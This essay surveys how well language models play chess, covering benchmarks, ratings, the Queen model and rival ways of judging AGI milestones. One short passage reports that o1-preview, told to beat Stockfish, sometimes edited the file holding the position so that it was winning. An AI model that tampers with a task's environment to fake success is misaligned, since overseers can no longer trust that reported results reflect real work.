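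The developer also used a probe, a simple program that predicts what is on each square from the numbers inside the network. The probe was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 64.5% for a baseline. The network therefore has some internal representation of the board, but it is unreliable and gets worse as the game goes on.

*ChessBench* (2026), a summary of a benchmark's results written by Anthropic's Claude in July 2026, puts this problem at the center of its case against language models. The benchmark's measure of keeping track of the board is called coherence:

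coherence = share of moves that are legal × share of games with no illegal move

GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, 0.915, which means that at least 91.5% of its games contained no illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764. Anyone who knows the rules would score close to 1.

The benchmark's rankings don't fit very well with the summary's claim that weak play follows from losing track of the board. GPT-5.4 ranked first in coherence (avoiding illegal moves) but only fourth in playing strength, at 1029, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third in coherence and first in strength, at 1149. Choosing good moves is evidently a partly separate skill from keeping track of the board, as Li and Jiang suggest.

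When the benchmark gave Claude Opus a list of the legal moves, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 8% to 73%. The summary treats this result as decisive, though it concedes that the model may have known the position and failed only to work out which moves were legal. The remaining 27% is also hard to attribute to losing track of the board, because the model only had to copy a move from the list.

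### Calculating ahead

Kolasani and colleagues counted a legal move as a blunder if it reduced the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, which does not reason at length before answering, blundered on 31.3% of its moves, compared with 4.2% for o4-mini at medium reasoning effort.

A chess engine updates the board perfectly as it calculates and returns to an earlier position when a line of play fails. A language model without written reasoning does a fixed amount of computation for each fragment of text, and it may have to produce its move within one or two fragments. Written reasoning lets it try a move, consider the reply and switch to a different move. But the model has to track the position correctly at every step, and one misplaced piece can make the rest of its analysis wrong.

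Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, tested how well models look ahead in 1,000 tactical puzzles. They asked each model for the best move and the line of play it expected to follow, and counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro often found a good move without correctly working out what would happen next. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided a mistake on its first move in 81.9% of the puzzles, but its whole line was free of mistakes in only 65.1%. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 82.5% and 66.9%.

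Published puzzles can end up in training data along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids this by using 100 new positions. To create them, a program plays six random moves for each side, then Stockfish continues the game at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish searches the resulting game for positions with a single best move that the weaker version did not play. The program discards most obvious captures. Models receive each position as text and can use up to a million output tokens to find the move.

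When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40%. Epoch AI's page on *GPT-5.2*, a model released the same week, gives it a score of 48% and lists the highest score by any model as 83%. Epoch AI reran the test in October 2026 with a setup that keeps models from running out of space before they answer, so these figures aren't exactly comparable with the original ones, but the improvement is still very large.

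Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, both got 75%, and the others got between 40% and 50%. Models score about five points lower on this sample than on the full set, so the best model is roughly level with the best of these players. The player rated 2400 took two minutes per puzzle, which allows far less reasoning than a million tokens of text.

Chess skill also varies a lot among models with similar general capabilities. Claude Opus 4.5, released less than three weeks before GPT-5.2, scores nearly the same on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, 152 against 155, but it got 14% on the chess puzzles. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) had found persistent weaknesses in all five kinds of chess understanding it tested.

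### From woeful to strong club player

In August 2025 Google and its data-science platform Kaggle launched Game Arena, a site where models compete at games, with a chess tournament for eight general models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says games are useful tests because they have a clear winner, they get harder as the opponents improve, and a model can't simply remember the answers. Google also acknowledged that specialized engines would beat every one of these models "without a doubt".

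OpenAI's o3 won the tournament, beating Grok 4 in the final. The Spectator called the quality of play "woeful", though most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. The openings often made sense, presumably because the models' training data contained so much about them. Almost every game began with the Sicilian Defense.

By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on Game Arena's chess leaderboard, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. Kelly (2026) writes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition", much as people do, while engines such as Stockfish calculate. Familiar ideas such as king safety and pawn structure appear in the models' written reasoning.

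On the Lichess-based leaderboard, Gemini 3 Flash is rated 328 with minimal reasoning, 649 with a low setting and 1866 with a medium one. This gain of over 1,500 points suggests that laborious calculation in words matters a great deal. If the model played mostly by intuition, limiting its reasoning should not hurt much, just as grandmasters still play very well with only a few seconds per move.

The same leaderboard has results for some of the newest models. Each model plays engines of known strength as well as other models, with these ratings as of early December 2026:

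| Model | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
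| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5, high | April 2026 | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |

The best models play far better than GPT-4 did, but newer models are not always stronger. GPT-5.5 rates far below o3, which is a year older, and GPT-5.6 Sol rates about the same as a 2023 model that costs less than four cents a game. GPT-6.2 Astra did not yet have a rating.

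Other tests rate the same models very differently. Bhaskar and colleagues put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, close to its leaderboard rating, but ChessBench puts it at 1149. Bhaskar's group rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, almost 500 points above its leaderboard rating. The tests use different opponents, prompts and rating scales. They also use few games, partly because games are expensive. Bhaskar and colleagues played 32 per model and often paid more than $15 for a single game by GPT-5.6 Sol.

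Even by the favorable figures, general models play much worse than Deep Blue did in 1997. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to very roughly 2130 on FIDE's scale. Kasparov was rated about 2800 when he lost to Deep Blue. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2130 would score about two points in 100 games against Kasparov.

### Queen

One language model, Queen, plays at about grandmaster level. Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton University released it in October 2026. It recommends a move, predicts how play will continue and explains both in English. The researchers rate it at 2697 on a scale tied to Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730 in fast games.

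Queen combines a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero with SmolLM3, a general language model with three billion parameters. Given a position, the Leela network produces a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Extra layers between the two models let SmolLM3 use these numbers as it writes the text.

Bhaskar and colleagues first trained only these connecting layers and some new symbols for squares and pieces. They used questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces stand on a column or which captures would be possible after a series of moves. They then trained Queen on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought Queen's rating to 1782.

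Seven further rounds of training added more than 900 points. In each round, Queen analyzed a position, picked three promising moves and analyzed the position after each. Another language model combined the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, and Queen trained on the result. This resembles AlphaZero's method of learning to imitate its own search, but it relied on Stockfish, which supplied a good move when all three of Queen's were poor. The researchers also used Stockfish's evaluations to throw out explanations that made the play worse.

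Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) emphasizes that the model rated only 514 without Leela's network. This is a little misleading, because nobody removed the network from the finished Queen. Bhaskar and colleagues ran the comparison at the early stage, when the complete model rated 1782:

| Early version | Rating | Puzzles with no mistake on the first move |
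|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Written list of pieces in place of Leela | 514 | 9.7% |
| Leela kept, board questions skipped | 514 | 1.3% |

Both models are rated 514 because the method gives that rating to any model that loses all 32 games. An older chess-trained language model in the study also lost every game and got the same rating. These models' true ratings could be lower.

The last row matters as much as the one above it because SmolLM3 could not use a strong chess network until it had learned to interpret the network's numbers. Queen's language side therefore had to learn at least enough about chess to connect those numbers with squares, pieces and moves.

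### Whose skill it is

Most of Queen's chess judgment probably comes from the engines. Novaknown reports that Leela's network alone rates 2987, so putting its knowledge into words loses 290 points. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have contributed mainly the style of the explanations. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced those explanations with fill-in-the-blank text based on Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation rules, the resulting model rated higher at each of the four stages they compared.

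To test whether Queen copies Leela's preferred move and then makes up a reason for it, Bhaskar and colleagues chose 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. Queen agreed with Leela's choice in 46.2% of them, and 14.7% of its choices were outside Leela's top five. This shows that Queen doesn't simply copy Leela. It is weaker evidence of independent judgment, because the choice of move hardly affects the result in these positions, and a noisy copy would also disagree fairly often.

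Queen's explanations are less impressive than its moves, and it can recommend an excellent move but give a wrong reason for it. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, rated the explanations 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly and without making things up, compared with 3.61 for its own. A model might favor its own work, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that Queen's explanations are a weakness.

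Human grandmasters also prepare with engines, and nobody credits Stockfish when they win. Stockfish played a similar role in training Queen. Leela's role is different because Queen uses Leela's network during every game, which a grandmaster would be banned for doing.

The network can fairly be described as part of Queen, as the visual system is part of a person, and Queen's rating is therefore genuine. But the rating doesn't support the argument from chess to general ability. Queen's developers gave it a component built only for chess, and that component's strength isn't evidence of what SmolLM3 could learn to do elsewhere.

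A general model that can run programs could send each position to Stockfish and play the move it returns. It would then beat any human, and for someone who just wants the best move, this is the sensible way to use it. But a win would be about as much evidence of chess ability as a win by a person who secretly got moves from an engine on a phone. It would show that the model can recognize when it needs help and operate a program, which are useful abilities but much easier than chess.

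Models can also win by tampering with the game instead of playing it. In early 2025, Palisade Research gave reasoning models access to a computer terminal and told them to beat Stockfish. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes altered the file that stored the position so that its own side was winning.

Writing a new engine is a better test. The model would do the work of Deep Blue's builders, and the engine it wrote would play the chess. Programmers have published alpha-beta search and many complete engines, so a model could reproduce much of the code from memory, but it would still have to produce a working program and find the mistakes in it. A strong result would be evidence of programming skill, which is useful for far more than chess.

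## 2019 to 2026: competing rules for reading a milestone

People who agree on what Deep Blue and GPT-4 did can still disagree about what it shows, because they use different rules to interpret a machine's success. One long-running disagreement is over whether a task should still count as a sign of intelligence after a machine has done it.

### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* (2004), her history of AI, that once AI researchers solve a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence. She called this an "odd paradox", since it leaves researchers with only unsolved problems. Others call it the AI effect. Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's slogan that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that as soon as people understand a system, they say it is just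 computation.

Taken literally, Tesler's slogan makes progress impossible, because a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it. This looks like a bias, and the computer scientist Michael Kearns has suggested that people may have it because they want to keep a special role for humans.

But dropping a task can also be reasonable. A teacher who admires a student's essay and then finds it online is right to think less of the student's writing ability. The essay is as good as it was, but the teacher now knows the student could have produced it without skill. Learning how a machine does a task can likewise justify thinking less of the machine's ability.

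Dropping a task as a milestone after a machine has done it is a correction if the machine's method did not need the ability the task was supposed to reveal, and a bias if the person would have dropped the task whatever the method was. Observers may struggle to tell which it is, but it helps if people say beforehand which methods would impress them. Hofstadter did this when he forecast that no program that only played chess would beat everyone. Deep Blue only played chess, so its success gave him a good reason to change his mind about the game.

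The case for dropping the biology exam is less clear. Evidence that the exam questions were in the training data would be a much better reason than the common objection that a language model only predicts words, because it would identify a specific way to pass without understanding biology. The objection describes how developers trained GPT-4, but doesn't explain how the model identified which nutrient limits the growth of algae.

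### How far a success should change someone's mind

Some invented numbers show how a correction works. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are generally intelligent, so the chance that a randomly chosen one is general is 0.1. Suppose that 90 of those 100 can do a certain task. How much a success reveals then depends on how many of the other 900 can do it too:

| Share of the other 900 that succeed | General systems that succeed | Others that succeed | Chance that a successful system is general |
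|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 90 | 450 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 0.10 |

Someone in 1957 who thought that almost no machine could play championship chess without general intelligence was using the first row, and could reasonably expect a champion to be general. Once it was clear that fast search and a good evaluation function were enough, the third row was closer to the truth. Moving from 0.91 to 0.17 is a large but unbiased change of opinion.

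Deep Blue's builders knew that it could only play chess, so nobody needed this calculation for it. The calculation is more useful for a system whose breadth is uncertain, such as the model Gates saw in September 2022. For such a system, the "others" have to include broad systems that fall short of general intelligence as well as narrow ones. Few of these could have earned a 5 in 2022. By 2026 even fairly small language models answered nearly all high-school science questions correctly, so a 5 in biology is now almost no evidence that a new model is generally intelligent.

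GPT-4 passed many exams, but how much this strengthens the evidence for generality depends on whether the results are independent. Suppose a system passes ten exams, each of which 90% of general systems and 50% of non-general systems can pass. If the results are independent, the odds of generality grow by a factor of (0.9/0.5)^10, or about 357, and the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.98. But if every system that can pass one exam by absorbing textbooks can pass the other nine in the same way, those nine add no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.17, where it was after one exam. GPT-4's results probably fell between these two cases.

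Nobody can count the other 900 systems, so a determined person can use this approach to get almost any answer by choosing a suitable number. If they write the number down, other people can at least dispute it.

### Skill that developers can buy

Since developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data, Chollet's 2019 paper proposes measuring something other than success. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out many details, his measure is

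intelligence = average over tasks of (value of the skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is high when the test situations are very different from those the system has learned from. As *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) explains, the definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general procedure exists for finding that length, so the formula is more of a guide to what matters than a quantity a tester can calculate.

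Deep Blue does badly by this measure because its builders gave it enormous priors, including the rules, features and openings, and it learned very little for itself. AlphaZero needed far less built-in knowledge but 44 million games of experience. GPT-4 started with no knowledge of biology and was trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. A student can earn a 5 after two or three years of classes, though the student also has priors, including whatever evolution built into the brain. Neither milestone is much evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense without an accounting of the priors and experience behind it.

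Chollet also designed ARC, a test made of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require knowledge only of basic notions such as objects and counting. According to *Continual-ARC* (November 2026), a person with a minute to spend on a puzzle from the current edition still does significantly better than a model that sees the same examples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The survey measures efficiency by the cost of running the systems, which is only part of what Chollet wants to count.

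ARC is now in its third edition, and each edition has been harder than the last. It has also become a milestone itself, and developers can prepare for it because they know what kind of puzzle to expect. *Continual-ARC* tries to get around this with a long stream of tasks. Software can generate new versions of first-edition puzzles on demand, and a model scores better if it uses less of its feedback allowance. This makes it easier to tell a skill from a remembered answer.

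*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that ARC measures aptitude at one kind of puzzle, in which case Chollet's reason for rejecting chess would also apply to his own test. More basically, *On a measure of intelligence* accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all intelligence is. A patient who needs a diagnosis would prefer a doctor who learned slowly and knows a lot to a fast learner in the first week of medical school.

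### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, take nearly the opposite approach. They worked at Google DeepMind and wanted a definition that people could use without first settling how a system works or whether it is conscious. They grade what a system can do in two ways: how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. These are some of their placements, which date from 2023:

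| Level | Performance, compared with people who have the skill | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Similar to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile | IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
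| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaZero | None yet |

This is a sensible way to compare Deep Blue with a chatbot. Deep Blue was much better at its one task than ChatGPT was at most of its many tasks, and there is no need to decide which was more advanced overall. Deep Blue also seems to belong a level below Stockfish, since it lost one game to Kasparov and drew three.

GPT-4's biology result is harder to place because a score of 5 put it somewhere between the 85th and 100th percentiles, a range that includes Competent, Expert and Virtuoso. Those percentiles also compare it with high-school students, while the levels refer to skilled adults. To reach a general level, a system must meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

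Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and how many a system has to pass. They also have two rules that do not fit together well. They write that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot do adequately. But they also expect the pass mark to be below 100%, because individual people have gaps too. Whether GPT-4's very poor chess disqualifies it depends on which rule one applies and whether chess is on the list.

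*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another objection, from the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that the scheme has five grades of performance but treats generality as all or nothing. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality as well, by the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. This would help classify the many systems that do more than one thing but far less than a person. But someone still has to decide what counts as a separate task. A model that can answer exam questions on biology, chemistry and psychology could be counted as having mastered three tasks or just the single task of answering exam questions.

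### A test battery for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing list of abilities. Dan Hendrycks, its lead author, also led the work on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

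The list has ten areas, and each is worth up to 10 points:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
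| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Science, which is part of general knowledge, is worth 2 points, divided among biology, physics and chemistry. An outstanding result in AP Biology could therefore add less than one point out of 100, apart from what it shows about reading and reasoning. The sample biology question asks for the final electron acceptor in cellular respiration, which is oxygen. GPT-4 already had full marks for science. Deep Blue would presumably have scored zero in every area because it could not read or hear the questions.

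The table also shows how little the biology exam could reveal about later progress. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but only one of those points came from general knowledge. Ten came from seeing and hearing, on which GPT-4 scored zero.

Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as learning something from recent experience and keeping it, such as remembering a correction and applying it unprompted the next week. A model with full marks everywhere else would score 90% without this ability. Calling it "90% of the way to AGI" would be misleading, because a person who could form no new memories would find it very hard to hold a job or live alone. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would understate such a model's abilities, because one zero would make the total zero.

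The objection that Sühr and colleagues made to human exams applies here too, perhaps more strongly, because the ten areas come from patterns in human test scores that may not hold for language models. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem but don't remove it. They test many specific abilities within each area and let testers use any questions they like, so developers cannot prepare for a fixed set. They also chose to weight the areas equally to reward breadth. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage would reduce GPT-5's score from 57% to 52%.

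*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels from 2023 and proposes a list of human cognitive abilities. It argues that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. A model's score is much easier to interpret if several hundred adults have attempted the same tasks under the same conditions.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

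Some people think the search for a threshold is unnecessary because machines have already passed any reasonable one. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that people would one day see the language models then available as the first AGIs. They compared these models to ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, which was slow and unreliable but could do any kind of calculation. Morris and colleagues replied that generality has to come with adequate performance, and that a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong does not yet perform well enough.

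Performance had improved a great deal by February 2026, when Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a similar case in *Nature*. Their fields range from philosophy to machine learning. According to Erika Johnson's account for UC San Diego, they think general intelligence requires breadth across many domains and more than superficial ability within them. They do not think it requires perfection, a human way of thinking, or mastery of every task, since no person has mastered every task.

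Chen and colleagues judged general intelligence by evidence that accumulates across three levels. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They concluded that the best language models had reached the first two, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

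Deep Blue doesn't qualify under this rule. In the passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues say the same of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic. GPT-4's biology score would be one piece of evidence among many. It would be well above the first level but short of what they require for the second.

Chen and colleagues also have an answer to Chollet. They respond to the criticism that language models need far more examples than children do by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. The two do play chess equally well, but if both took up shogi, the one who learned chess in a year would probably improve faster. The ability to learn something new is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

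The philosophers who commented at Daily Nous were mostly unconvinced. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues begin their essay by defining AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics object that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, they call the objection biased toward humans, although their own definition was about humans. They point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence requires movement, but it doesn't show that a system without a body can do almost all of those tasks.

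Tim Maudlin objected that behavior alone can't establish intelligence. He asked readers to imagine an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible typed message. It would converse perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin accepted that the table could never exist in practice, but he thought it still proved his point. Shannon's dictionary of about 10^43 chess positions applies the same idea to a single game. When a person says something clever, the listener also knows that a human brain produced it without help from a phone. Maudlin compared this to judging fruit at a glance, which works in a grocery store unless the shopper knows that someone has been making very good imitations.

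Maudlin is right that knowing how an answer was produced is legitimate evidence. In the earlier calculation, imitations increase the number of other systems that succeed. But the lookup table example doesn't show that language models are imitations. GPT-4 did well on the 2022 written biology questions, which it had probably not seen before, so it probably wasn't looking up the answers.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) goes further. He argues that people do not yet know how the brain produces intelligent behavior, but they do know that a language model works by statistically predicting text. In his view, that mechanism is enough to explain what the model does, so there is no need to bring in intelligence as well. This is close to the attitude Brooks complained about. It would also imply that people will no longer be intelligent once neuroscientists fully explain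 the brain. An explanation at one level does not rule out an explanation at another. Deep Blue's choice of Be4 resulted both from electrical signals in 480 chips and from looking 12 plies ahead.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argues that Chen and colleagues have quietly redefined AGI, which originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. It describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. An exam that marks only the final answer would miss this difference, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a model.

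Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down the proofs that language models had found by early 2026. The proofs solved isolated problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which had stayed open mainly because few people had worked on them. This objection was reasonable at the time, but it would not apply to a proof of a famous problem.

Much of the dispute is about what "general intelligence" means. Chen and colleagues ask whether a model has the broad competence of an individual person, while many of their critics ask whether it can do everything that people collectively can do, or whether it thinks as people do. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the argument to functionalism, the view that a mind is whatever behaves and functions like one. A test score is unlikely to persuade readers who reject that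 view. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog's reply, finds that the essay slips between "general intelligence" and "AGI" and concludes that the question is a bigger problem than the answer.

### Looking at effects instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had criticized the use of exams to test GPT-4, argue in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* that a company's announcement that it had built AGI should not change what anyone does. The atomic bomb was a true milestone, they say, because the explosion left no doubt that it worked and the consequences were immediate. By contrast, they expect people to keep arguing about whether AGI exists. They also expect the economy to take decades to absorb it, as it did with electricity and computers, because companies first have to develop products, train workers and reorganize.

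They also separate capability, what a system can do, from power, what people allow it to do. A model might be able to design medical experiments better than any researcher, but it could not replace the researcher unless society let it run those experiments on patients.

This rule fits chess well. Deep Blue's victory changed little for chess players, who were affected only once strong engines ran on home computers and phones. The biology score had no effect of its own either. By this rule, the important question is whether tutors such as Khanmigo help students learn biology, which depends partly on how teachers use them.

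Narayanan and Kapoor's chess example shows how odd a definition based on performance can be, since a model with internet access could count as superhuman simply by downloading an engine. Morris and colleagues would require only a demonstration of what a system can do, not deployment, because laws and social attitudes can delay deployment for reasons unrelated to ability. Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. A government studying unemployment should look at adoption, but adoption is a weaker measure of what machines can do.

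The main weakness of waiting for effects is that they come late. Some may also not require wide adoption. AI could greatly speed up AI research inside a few companies, for example, before most businesses have changed anything. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will, but they say they could be wrong and call for early warning systems, so they do want milestones of a kind, though not ones called AGI. Narayanan has also described a future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a system capable of this would be AGI or very close to it.

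### Warning signs chosen in advance

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to choose such early warnings in *Artificial Canaries*, a paper named after the birds that coal miners used to detect poisonous gas. A group of experts lists the abilities that might lead to some important development, rather than one person naming an impressive task. The experts then draw a diagram with an arrow from each ability to those it would make easier. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a good warning sign, because progress on it would bring progress on many others. The warning gives the public and governments time to respond.

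The diagram shows what went wrong with chess. When Shannon called the game a wedge for more important problems, he was in effect drawing arrows from chess to each of them, but the kind of chess program that won helped with very few. By contrast, a machine that can read and answer questions in ordinary English is useful for almost any subject, and the Halo systems had failed at this part of the biology exam. If Gates had drawn a diagram, the most important item would have been answering unfamiliar questions in plain English, with biology as one example.

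An earlier list of canaries shows how hard they are to choose. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarizes an article that suggested three: machines that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. ChatGPT arrived less than three years later and could answer complex queries fairly well. It led many more people to pay attention to the risks of AI, which was the purpose of the list, but nobody had agreed beforehand what should happen next.

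Experts also have to draw the arrows correctly. Simon and Newell were leading experts in 1957, and they expected chess, theorems and music to come from the same kind of progress. A group can correct one member's mistakes but not an assumption they all share. Writing the diagram down lets people use a later success to find which arrows were wrong, instead of arguing again about whether the task required intelligence.

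### A famous proof and an easy exam

Two events in November 2026 tested these rules. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

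Four days after the proof appeared, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Claude could not have memorized the proof, because nobody had one, so the most common objection to exam scores does not apply. The proof is also a counterexample to the claim that language models solve only problems that mathematicians have neglected. Chen and colleagues had reserved their third level for revolutionary discoveries, and a proof of the best-known open problem in mathematics is a strong candidate.

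A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be weak evidence that a system is general. In the table of 1,000 systems, 90% of the general ones could do the task. But people are generally intelligent, and none of them had proved the hypothesis in 167 years. Suppose that one general system in 1,000 could find a proof, and one non-general system in 10,000 could. A success would then raise the probability that a system is general from 0.1 to about 0.53. If the two rates were equal, a success would not change the probability. The proof would demonstrate extraordinary mathematical ability, which is important whether or not the system is general.

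It is also unclear whose success it was. Alpöge guided the approach, at least until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as he put it in a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Deep Blue's builders had told it what to look for, though they could not have chosen its moves. Alpöge's help was closer to a colleague's, and it is hard to say how far Claude would have got alone.

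The proof would earn very different amounts of credit under the other rules. In *A Definition of AGI*, it would earn no additional points, because GPT-5 already had all ten for mathematics and the definition requires only what a well-educated adult can do. Morris and colleagues would presumably call it superhuman performance by a general system on a narrow set of tasks, which their scheme allows for. Chollet would want to know how much data and computing the proof took. Narayanan and Kapoor would wait to see how people use it.

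*Humanity's First Exam* separates two things that an ordinary score combines: the best a model can do and how reliably it does it. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly each time, independently of its other attempts. In four attempts,

- the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.03^4, or more than 99.999%;
- the chance of four right answers is 0.97^4, or about 89%.

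Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions in groups of four close variants and asked each question repeatedly. The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the most reliable, at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between best and reliable performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

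A failure at an easy task can outweigh a success at a hard one. Suppose 99% of general systems would pass a simple counting test, but only half of other systems would. Failing the test would multiply the odds that a system is not general by 50. If its earlier record had put the probability that it is general at 0.91, the failure would lower that probability to 0.17.

Those figures are too harsh, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam is therefore a collection of known weak spots, and its results do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. People also make careless mistakes, especially when asked nearly the same question many times, and a fair comparison would hold them to the same standard of consistency. Still, the models' mistakes are not all carelessness, because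 they cluster heavily in vision, where GPT-5 got only 4 points out of 10.

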